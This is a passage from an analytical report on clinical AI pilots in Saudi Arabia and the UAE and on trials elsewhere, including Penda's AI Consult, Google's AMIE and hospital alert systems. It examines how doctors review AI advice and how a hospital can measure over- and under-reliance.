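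Slow expansion is probably good for patients. Dr. Hua's results in asthma are almost no help in predicting how well it would handle a rash, which it would have to judge from a photograph, or abdominal pain, for which a doctor would normally press on the patient's abdomen. Each new group of diseases needs its own exclusions and, where possible, its own silent trial.

Synyi says it chose Saudi Arabia because people there are relatively accepting of autonomous AI and because it already had local partners, which let it deploy and test quickly. It plans to take the clinic to other countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and later to Indonesia and more African countries where doctors are scarce. A health ministry there might reasonably accept a higher error rate than a Saudi hospital would, if the alternative were no doctor at all. But it would have fewer doctors to act as gatekeepers, so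 it would need to know how Dr. Hua performs without them. A Saudi approval based on plans that doctors had reviewed would not show this.

### Abu Dhabi's record assistant and Ossi

Abu Dhabi's AI tools cover more patients than Al-Ahsa's but are allowed to do less. In October 2026 M42, a large healthcare group in the emirate, launched a platform called Ossi. *Abu Dhabi's M42 launches AI platform to give doctors more time* (Al Nowais, 2026) describes four main AI agents that work alongside the electronic medical record and will be available at seven M42 centres. An agent here is software that carries out a multi-step task instead of just answering a question.

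M42 presents Ossi mainly as a way to reduce doctors' administrative work. Under Abu Dhabi's 2025 standard, clinicians keep the final decision whatever the agents produce, but different agents' outputs may need different kinds of review. A doctor can quickly check a note of a conversation they just took part in. A summary of ten years of records takes much longer to check, and a proposed treatment needs the doctor's own clinical judgement. A hospital that adopts a platform with several agents should therefore list what each agent does and set a review for each, rather than rely on one rule that a doctor reviews the output. M42 has not published an evaluation of Ossi's accuracy.

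Ossi also runs an assistant inside Malaffi, the exchange that lets Abu Dhabi's hospitals and clinics share patients' records. In November, *Abu Dhabi Deploys AI Assistant Across National Records* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the assistant summarises patients' histories and answers doctors' questions about them. Malaffi holds more than 14 million patient profiles and four billion clinical records. The assistant does not recommend care, and regulators say that decisions stay with doctors.

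Summarising can still affect treatment. For the woman with pneumonia in the earlier example, an assistant that searches every hospital's records might have found her penicillin allergy within seconds, if another hospital had recorded and shared it. But if the assistant left the allergy out of its summary, the physician might have felt surer that she had none and not asked her about it. Yesil says the main risk is that busy physicians may accept the generated history instead of reading the original documents. He also doubts that the assistant will save time if doctors have to check its work.

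No sign-off step would catch such an omission, because the doctor approves the treatment, not the summary behind it. A hospital could test for it fairly easily by taking 300 records that contain a serious drug allergy, asking the assistant to summarize each one, and counting how many summaries mention the allergy. It could do the same for blood thinners, kidney disease and pregnancy. The test should include records where the information is old, appears only once or conflicts with a later entry, because a busy doctor would miss these too. Neither M42 nor the Department of Health has published figures of this kind.

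The department had broader plans in 2023, when it signed an agreement to bring M42's language model, Med42, into the emirate's healthcare. Its announcement, *The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi partners with M42* (2023), listed support for developing personalised treatment as a possible use. Three years later, the assistant in Malaffi retrieves and summarises records, although the department's new AI Clinician Framework allows for systems that do more. Starting with retrieval is sensible because a doctor can check a summary against the original record, whereas a treatment plan may have no single right answer to check against.

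In *Abu Dhabi hospitals to use AI to take paperwork out*, Iqbal (2026) interviewed executives at two of the emirate's private hospital groups, NMC Healthcare and Burjeel Holdings, who similarly want AI to take over documentation and administration. Burjeel's chief medical officer, Mohammad Fityan, called AI "an additional layer of support" for radiologists and physicians.

### Fourteen risk scores for every resident

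Abu Dhabi's patient risk profile comes closer to giving advice. It estimates each person's chance of developing 14 diseases, including diabetes and several cancers, and shows the doctor which test results and visits the estimate is based on. Ibrahim Al Jallaf, who directs digital health at the Department of Health, described it in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi uses AI to predict diabetes and cancer risk* (2025). By October 2025 it covered the emirate's whole population and was available in every hospital and clinic there.

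The profile does not order tests or prescribe. A doctor might see that a patient has a medium risk of diabetes, read the reasons and decide whether to act. No one signs off the score itself, which appears whether or not the doctor agrees with it. The doctor also has to guess what a label such as "medium" means. If 4% of people with that label develop diabetes within five years, advice on diet may be enough, but if 40% do, most doctors would want to test these patients and follow them closely.

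Covering 14 diseases at once also produces more false alarms. If each score wrongly marked 5% of healthy people as high-risk, and the errors were independent, about half of healthy people would get at least one false warning. The share would be lower in practice because the errors overlap. For example, the same person may get warnings for both diabetes and heart disease. Even so, some people would have scans and biopsies they didn't need, and others would worry for years about a cancer they never get. A hospital that evaluates such a tool should measure the number of warnings per person as well as the accuracy for each disease.

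Al Jallaf said that the profile helps people live longer because doctors catch disease earlier. That may turn out to be true, but the published description gives no accuracy figures, and any effect on lifespan would take many years to show. The simplest test would have been to connect a randomly chosen half of the emirate's clinics a year before the rest, then compare how many patients in each half had tests, diagnoses and complications. The emirate can no longer run that test because every clinic is already connected.

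The department could still check the predictions by running the model on records as they stood five years ago and counting how many people in each risk group went on to develop the disease. This would show doctors how often people rated "medium" develop it, though not whether the profile improves anyone's health. The department should report the results separately for citizens and foreign workers. Al Jallaf emphasised that the model uses a person's entire record since birth, but many foreign workers arrive as adults, so the model may have only a short history for them, which could make a sick person look healthy.

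### Amal's interviews before the consultation

Emirates Health Services, which runs public hospitals and clinics for the federal government, began introducing a system called Amal in February 2026. It launched Amal with the developer, Boston Health AI, at the World Health Expo in Dubai (Geo News, 2026). Amal interviews patients in Arabic, English or Urdu before they see the doctor and writes a summary (Digital Watch, *UAE launches first AI clinical platform*). Boston Health AI says this reduces paperwork and mental load for clinicians.

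Amal gathers information, and the physician who reads its summary also sees the patient. This makes it safer than the Al-Ahsa arrangement in one important respect, because the physician can repeat any question. But a physician who reads a tidy summary that lists no chest pain may be less likely to ask about it, even if the patient misunderstood the question or didn't want to mention the pain to a machine.

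Interviewing patients in their own language could be a real improvement in a country where doctor and patient often share only a second language. It also means that Emirates Health Services needs to test the system separately in each of three languages. Speakers of Gulf, Egyptian and Levantine Arabic use different words for common symptoms, and a translation error would be hard to spot because the English summary would still read fluently. A bilingual clinician could compare the summary with the full interview for a sample of patients in each language and count what is missing, invented or mistranslated.

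Boston Health AI says that more than 50 healthcare facilities in Pakistan used the platform in over 30,000 patient interactions before it launched in the Emirates. These figures show that clinics can run the platform, but they don't measure how many of its summaries were right. They also come mainly from another health system, with a different mix of languages and diseases.

### Saudi hospital studies and surveys

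Saudi researchers have published more about AI in hospitals than the companies behind these pilots have, but little of it concerns treatment advice under sign-off. *AI in Health Care Service Quality*, a systematic review of AI in Saudi healthcare, included only three studies of diagnostic accuracy. In one, researchers used records from King Fahad University Hospital to predict how severe patients' COVID-19 would become, and reported 95% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99. These results are strong, but they come from past records. The Toronto kidney model also did well on past scans before it failed its first silent trial.

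*A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, a study in Riyadh, is a better model for how to report a pilot. It evaluated Sahl AI, which listens to a consultation and writes the note. The researchers first developed and adjusted the system, testing its feasibility on 64 encounters. The notes averaged 42.2 out of 45 on a standard measure of documentation quality. They then tested the adjusted system on another 55 encounters in family medicine clinics, 40 in Arabic and 15 in English, using independent, blinded evaluators.

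The study included only fifteen English encounters, too few to compare the two languages. It had no comparison group of doctors writing their own notes, so it can't show that the software improved anything. It also tested documentation, where the doctor has heard everything the software works from. But the paper does report how many cases there were, which ones the team used for development and who judged the notes. Synyi has published none of this for Dr. Hua, whose mistakes could do more harm.

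Seha Virtual Hospital, a Ministry of Health service that supports remote care, has used AI for work closer to diagnosis. *Exploring the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Saudi Arabia's Healthcare Sector* describes the hospital's use of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, South Korean software that reads chest X-rays and helps prioritise critical cases, including during the Hajj pilgrimage. Even if a radiologist later reads every scan, nobody signs off the order of the queue. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the patient may wait longer than before, so an evaluation should measure waiting times for missed cases as well as the average.

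Seha Virtual Hospital ran a study of iSelfie.ai, a platform for detecting heart disease early, with more than 1,000 participants in several regions. The Saudi Ministry of Health's *Seha Virtual Hospital Validates AI Superiority in Heart Diagnosis* (2025) announced the results. The Saudi Food and Drug Authority approved the study, but that approval does not cover routine use of the product. Before relying on the claim of superiority, a hospital would need to know what the researchers compared the platform with and which reference standard they used.

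Surveys of doctors are also common. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* surveyed physicians in Saudi Arabia, and *Physician readiness for artificial intelligence integration in clinical screening and diagnosis* (Abu Alsoud, Abu Alsoud and colleagues, 2026) surveyed physicians at several centres in Jeddah. Both studies are cross-sectional, meaning they questioned each doctor once. According to *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, earlier research has mostly covered doctors' general awareness and acceptance of AI, often within one specialty or city.

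Before a pilot, such surveys can show whether doctors want training, worry about liability or expect the software to slow them down, and a hospital can act on all of these. They don't measure whether doctors would catch a wrong recommendation. Doctors at two hospitals could report the same level of trust, even if those at one reject most of the bad advice and those at the other accept nearly all of it. Opinions may also change after a month of using a real system, so a hospital should repeat the survey during the pilot and compare the answers with the log.

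### The pilots compared

| Pilot | Task | Reviewer | Published evidence | Stated next step or current reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hua, Al-Ahsa | Interviews patients and proposes a diagnosis and treatment | A doctor, who signs the plan without seeing the patient | A company error rate with no definition or case count; no trial results | Saudi approval, about 50 conditions and more clinics |
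| Ossi, Abu Dhabi | Four agents that work alongside the medical record, mainly to cut administration | The treating doctor | None on accuracy | Use at seven M42 centres |
| Malaffi assistant, Abu Dhabi | Summarises records and answers doctors' questions | The treating doctor, who decides on care but does not sign off the summary | None on accuracy | Already part of the record exchange |
| Patient risk profile, Abu Dhabi | Estimates the risk of 14 diseases and shows the reasons | The treating doctor, who decides whether to act | None on accuracy or health outcomes | Already in every hospital and clinic |
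| Amal, Emirates Health Services | Interviews patients and summarises their answers | The physician, who then sees the patient | Company usage figures from Pakistan | Introduction across the public network |

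## Trials of supervised AI outside the Gulf

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain that uses the language model AI Consult, has published far more about its software than any of the Gulf pilots has. Researchers have scored the model's advice, compared clinicians who had it with colleagues who did not, and phoned thousands of patients to ask whether they had recovered. AI Consult improved clinicians' notes, but it is uncertain whether it improved patients' health, even after a randomised trial with 9,691 patients.

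AI Consult comments on a plan the clinician has already made, so these results are only indirect evidence about sign-off. The evidence from Google's first study of AMIE with real patients, in which a physician watched every conversation live, is also indirect. Hospital alerts that do much less than either system have shown the clearest effects on survival.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

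Penda's own quality team audited 100 early cases and found no unsafe advice. The physician panel described earlier found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of later visits to the same clinics. At that rate, a sample of 100 cases would contain no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 samples, so the two groups probably applied different standards. A hospital should not leave the safety audit to the team that introduced the software.

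According to the panel's review in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 67 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. If each of the 115 affected visits had exactly one, clinicians stopped only about 42% of them. However, in 118 visits, clinicians fully removed a risk in their original notes after using the software.

Penda rebuilt the software in January 2025 to run by itself. When a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next one, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's answer returns in under three seconds on average, with a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

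- Green: a tick appears, and the clinician carries on.
- Yellow: a bell rings, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
- Red: a pop-up appears, which the clinician has to acknowledge but does not have to obey.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that busy clinics would not fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. For a time, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and another alert. Clinicians also waited in case a warning was coming, until Penda added the green tick.

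### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the software, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and looked for errors. The main results come from March and April:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Plausible range | Visits needed to avoid one error |
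|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These gains are useful, but errors were common to begin with. The figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. A green tick was also weak reassurance, since the physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the software's last rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

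Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. Such disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it does not account for the result. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. Software that prompts clinicians to write more will make a visit look better in the notes, even if the patient gets the same care. OpenAI also paid for the study, employed several of its authors and chose the physicians who rated the visits.

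At first, the software made little difference. In February, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts were generated but not shown. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and discussed real cases in which an alert had helped. It told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. It also asked them to write their notes during the visit, so that alerts would arrive before patients collected their medicine.

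The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in February, which could have been due to chance, to 13%. These improvements can't all be attributed to coaching, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during February. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the software, since by the end 35% of their visits triggered a red alert at the first check, down from 45%.

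A hospital that copies this programme should be careful about using the rate of unresolved alerts as a target, because a clinician who correctly rejects a wrong alert counts as having left it unresolved and so scores worse than one who follows it. By April, the tenth of Penda's clinicians with the lowest rates had almost no unresolved alerts. They may have been excellent clinicians, or they may have been doing whatever made the alerts go away. To find out, a hospital would have to check whether the alerts they followed were correct.

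Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### The 2026 randomised trial

A stronger test, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began four days after the rollout ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the same record system with AI Consult switched on (52 officers) or off (51). Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, leaving out emergencies and routine visits such as vaccinations.

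Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which of the problems patients reported counted as treatment failures. Failures included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

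Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, instead found 23% lower odds of failure with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can turn a result around:

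| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 112 of 5,000 (2.2%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

In this example, AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic but looks harmful overall because more of the patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are common. The adjustment in the real trial also stops a few busy clinicians from dominating the result.

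The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. A hospital planning a similar trial could avoid much of the difficulty by randomising clinicians within each clinic, as Penda had done in the rollout.

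### Better plans, similar outcomes

The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. They were clearly more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the clinician had AI Consult. The trial still found no reduction in treatment failures, for several reasons.

Most of the patients would have recovered anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many illnesses in primary care clear up without much treatment, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may change few outcomes. Without the software, 98 in 100 patients recovered, which left little room for improvement.

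The trial was also too small to detect an effect of the likely size. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions about clustering and dropout, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Care may also have changed less than the notes did. The researchers found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, whether clinicians wrongly prescribed malaria drugs, or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall measurably, by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents to run.

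The comparison group also had some exposure to AI, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Some of its clinicians had probably used AI Consult until a few days earlier, and the rollout suggests that clinicians keep part of what they learn from it. Colleagues in the same building could swap ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access. Penda's existing standards would shrink the difference too, since an older reminder system had already raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

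The researchers found no sign that AI Consult harmed anyone. Seventeen patients in the comparison group and 14 in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, and an independent review linked none of the serious events to the software. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial could not rule out rare harms and was not designed to show non-inferiority. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. That range would have met a non-inferiority margin of, for example, five extra failures per 1,000, but the researchers had not set a margin in advance.

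### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The same panel examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The panel then judged whether clinicians had been justified in how far they followed it:

| Response to the advice | Cases | Justified, according to the panel |
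|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 232 (23.2%) | 18 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) |

Under-reliance was widespread. Clinicians rejected the advice outright more than five times as often as the panel found it unsafe, and the panel considered nearly all of those rejections mistaken. Unlike in the rollout, nobody offered extra incentives to use the software, which may be another reason patients' outcomes hardly changed.

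The panel may have judged too harshly because it worked from the written record, while the clinician had met the patient and might have known that they could not afford a test or had refused a referral. The sample also contained only red alerts, so it excluded any errors that AI Consult missed and marked green.

The inattention that led clinicians to under-rely on AI at Penda could lead them to over-rely on it in a clinic like the one in Al-Ahsa. At Penda, a clinician who is too busy to think about an alert can acknowledge it and keep their own plan. Under sign-off, the AI writes the draft, and the easiest thing for a busy clinician to do is approve it. The under-reliance at Penda therefore doesn't show that clinicians are naturally sceptical and would review drafts strictly.

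### AMIE with real patients in Boston

In Google's g-AMIE study, actors played the patients and a physician reviewed each case afterwards. From April to November 2025, researchers tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with a physician connected throughout each chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients who completed a typed chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and then told the patient which diagnoses they might want to discuss with their doctor.

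A physician watched each chat through a shared screen, with their camera off. The physician had to stop the chat if they feared someone might come to harm, if the AI made the patient very distressed, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to read every transcript, a step any hospital could copy at little cost.

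The supervisors never stopped a chat but spoke up in three cases: to rule out an emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. A later version of the study in *The Lancet* has a higher count. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

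A hundred chats without a stop is encouraging, but if 3% of chats needed stopping, this would still happen about one time in twenty. The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Two patients got past these exclusions because the reason for the visit in their record was not what they wanted to talk about. One raised a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, and both left the study during the chat.

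To measure AMIE's accuracy, three physicians read each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The match was among the top three for 75% of patients and first for 56%.

The final diagnoses used to judge AMIE's accuracy were not fully independent of it. The treating doctors received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, and in 52 of the 98 cases the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test. Accuracy was somewhat lower, but still high, in the 46 cases that a test confirmed. The team also switched to a faster version of the underlying model after 50 patients because replies had become slow, so the results come from two versions of the system.

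Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the comparison was unfair to AMIE, which had only the chat, while the doctors had examined the patients and read their records. The doctors had also often seen AMIE's notes, so the comparison can't show how they would have done without its help.

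Nobody saw AMIE's treatment plans during the study, so nobody could approve or reject them. In effect, the plans were in a silent trial while the conversation was live. The study therefore supports letting AMIE interview selected patients under supervision, but it provides no evidence on how well physicians would catch a bad plan.

AMIE's confidence also did not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Brodeur and colleagues found that this confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not AMIE was getting closer to the right answer. If a hospital sent physicians only the cases where AMIE's confidence was low, many of AMIE's mistakes would go unreviewed.

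Doctors who had read AMIE's notes found them helpful in 33 of 44 visits. In another 16 visits, the doctor had no chance to read them, partly because research staff had to send the notes by email. Google's announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), echoes interviews with ten of the doctors, who said patients arrived better prepared and rapport came more quickly. This may be right, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that visits went better than they would have without AMIE, or that patients were healthier afterwards. Having one physician watch the chat and another see the patient also takes more staff time than an ordinary visit.

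Google plans to fill this gap with Included Health, a US virtual care company. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a nationwide trial that would compare AI with standard practice for consenting patients. The trial needed ethics board approval before it could start, and no results had appeared by early December. The announcement does not specify the main outcome or what a clinician would have to approve, and both will determine how much the trial can show about sign-off.

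### Hospital alerts and deaths

Hospital patients are sicker than Penda's, so an effect on survival is easier to detect. The best-known early result came from TREWS, the sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. In the 2022 study described earlier, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without the software. If clinicians confirm half of all alerts in time, and their speed accounts for the whole 3.3-point difference, the average benefit across all those patients would be about 1.7 points. It would be smaller still if clinicians would have recognised some of the cases quickly without an alert. A hospital that buys such a system will therefore probably see deaths fall by less than 3.3 points.

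Randomised trials have since given firmer evidence for other alerts. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial of software that reads heart tracings and warns physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients in Taiwan, 3.6% died within 90 days when physicians received the warnings, compared with 4.3% when they did not.

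*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of CONCERN, which scores patients' risk of deterioration using signs of worry in how nurses record their observations. The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,900 patient stays. The risk of death was 36% lower in units where staff could see the score, and stays were 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, perhaps because staff acted sooner on patients who were getting worse.

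These results don't carry over to every alert. When Scott and colleagues randomised the timing of septic shock alerts, patients got treatment no sooner. The results also don't carry over to software that proposes a diagnosis and a treatment. Alerts direct staff to a patient, and staff still work out what is wrong. A mistaken alert usually wastes a few minutes, whereas a mistaken treatment plan can do direct harm if the reviewer approves it.

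| Study | Comparison | Patient outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult rollout, 2025 | Clinicians with and without AI | Feeling no better after 8 days | No clear difference; most patients did not respond |
| AI Consult trial, 2026 | Clinicians with and without AI | Treatment failure within 14 days | No clear difference |
| AMIE in Boston, 2026 | None | None that could show a benefit | No safety stops in 100 chats |
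| TREWS, 2022 | Prompt and late confirmation of alerts | Death in hospital | Lower with prompt confirmation, but not randomised |
| Heart-tracing alerts, 2024 | Physicians with and without warnings | Death within 90 days | Lower with warnings |
| CONCERN, 2025 | Hospital units with and without the score | Death in hospital and length of stay | Both lower with the score |

Language models are now being tested in hospital trials as well. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, randomised complex heart cases to usual care or care assisted by the language model AMIE. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a San Diego trial with all 66 regular attending physicians at two emergency departments. A language model checked whether each patient's care had met the US government's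 sepsis standard, and half the physicians received feedback when the patient was discharged. Feedback at that point is too late to help that patient, or to harm them if the model is wrong. The main outcome was compliance with the standard, and deaths within 30 days were a secondary outcome.

That choice is difficult for anyone designing such a trial. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can more easily attribute a change to the model when the measure is close to the model's work, while deaths matter more but have many other causes. In the Penda trial, AI Consult was a clear success judged by clinicians' notes, but the result for treatment failures was inconclusive, which shows the risk of relying on either type of measure alone.

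Few hospitals can enrol the 36,000 patients that a conclusive trial might need. A more realistic plan is to choose an outcome between the two that is common enough to measure and still matters to patients. For the sore throat software described earlier, this could be the share of patients who take an antibiotic they don't need. For a sepsis alert, it could be the time until patients with confirmed sepsis get their first dose of antibiotics. The hospital should still count deaths and admissions to check for serious harm, but there will rarely be enough of them to prove a benefit.

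A clinician made the final decision in all of these trials, and none tested what happens when clinicians review fewer cases. The best evidence on that comes from breast screening, where researchers have randomised women to have their scans read by fewer radiologists.

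## Measuring whether clinicians' trust follows accuracy

Before a hospital reduces review, it needs to know how well its clinicians review now. Asking them how much they trust the system won't show this, because clinicians can doubt a recommendation and still accept it. The hospital has to compare their decisions with the system's accuracy, and a single acceptance rate is not enough for that.

### Two acceptance rates instead of one

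Suppose clinicians review 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right. They accept 171 of the right ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. They have accepted three-quarters of the wrong recommendations, but a manager might still conclude that they trust the system about the right amount, because their overall acceptance rate of 93% is close to its 90% accuracy.

Other reviewers could have the same overall rate and catch far more errors, or almost none:

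| Reviewers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinicians above | 171 of 180 | 15 of 20 | 93% |
| Careful reviewers | 180 of 180 | 6 of 20 | 93% |
| Reviewers who reject 14 at random | About 167 of 180 | About 19 of 20 | 93% |

The share of wrong advice that clinicians accept measures over-reliance, and the share of right advice that they reject measures under-reliance. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shows how well they tell the two apart. It is 20 percentage points for the clinicians in the first row, 70 for the careful reviewers and about zero for those who reject at random. A hospital should still report both rates, because clinicians with a respectable gap can reject much of the right advice. Those who accept 60% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice have a gap of 50 points and would catch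 18 of the 20 errors, but they would also reject 72 good recommendations.

A clinician can reject a wrong recommendation and still make a wrong decision, so the hospital has to score the clinician's final decision as well as the system's advice.

As Jackson and colleagues argue, how readily a clinician should accept advice depends on how accurate they would be without it. A junior doctor who would be right in 70% of cases should usually follow a system that is right in 90%, unless they have information the system lacks, such as an allergy. A specialist who would be right in 95% has much less reason to follow it. A hospital can estimate clinicians' own accuracy from the random tenth of cases, suggested earlier, in which they record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice.

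The 75% in the example is a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 wrong recommendations. The true share could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. Narrowing that range to ten percentage points either way takes about 70 wrong recommendations. The hospital would have to score about 700 recommendations to find that many if the system is wrong 10% of the time, and about 3,500 if it is wrong 2%. Hospitals also have no standard method to copy. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people's beliefs about an AI system change with use, cites recent reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated decisions.

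### What clinicians say and what they do

Most research measures trust in medical AI by asking clinicians about it. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of these, 41 used clinicians' own ratings, 17 looked at behaviour such as overrides, and only six compared clinicians' reliance with whether the AI was right. In 28 of the 57, clinicians reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. The reviewers warn against treating such increases as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately.

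Surveys can show where clinicians expect AI to be useful, but whether their trust is calibrated depends on where the software is accurate. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians in which 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% said so for patients in intensive care or for emergency patients without a diagnosis. The sepsis model tested at Mass General Brigham ranked patients best in the emergency department, where the surveyed clinicians' trust was among the lowest. The survey was not about that model, so the clinicians may have been right about the AI they had in mind. In the same survey, 79% agreed that over-reliance is a risk to patients, but some of them might still not notice their own over-reliance.

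Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* described their trust as conditional. A senior cardiologist wanted proof that a system worked safely in the hospital's own patients before trusting it fully. This is a good reason to show clinicians the silent trial's results before the pilot starts.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel and gave each person 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they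 were to act on it. They then learned whether the advice had been right, and gained or lost ten points.

The ratings followed accuracy to some extent. Before learning the answer, participants rated wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than right advice, after adjustment for other factors. But they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). Overall they accepted 66% of the recommendations, although fewer than half were right.

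Half the participants had 45 seconds per case. When participants didn't record a decision in time, which happened 50 times, the researchers counted it as a rejection. Leaving these out changes the figures only slightly, to 52% of wrong advice accepted and 13% of right advice rejected. A bigger weakness is that 87% of the participants were nurses, who don't usually make all of these diagnoses themselves. ChatGPT also drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook, and one physician provided the only expert review. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how physicians would do, but the study does show why a hospital can't infer from low ratings that clinicians are rejecting bad advice.

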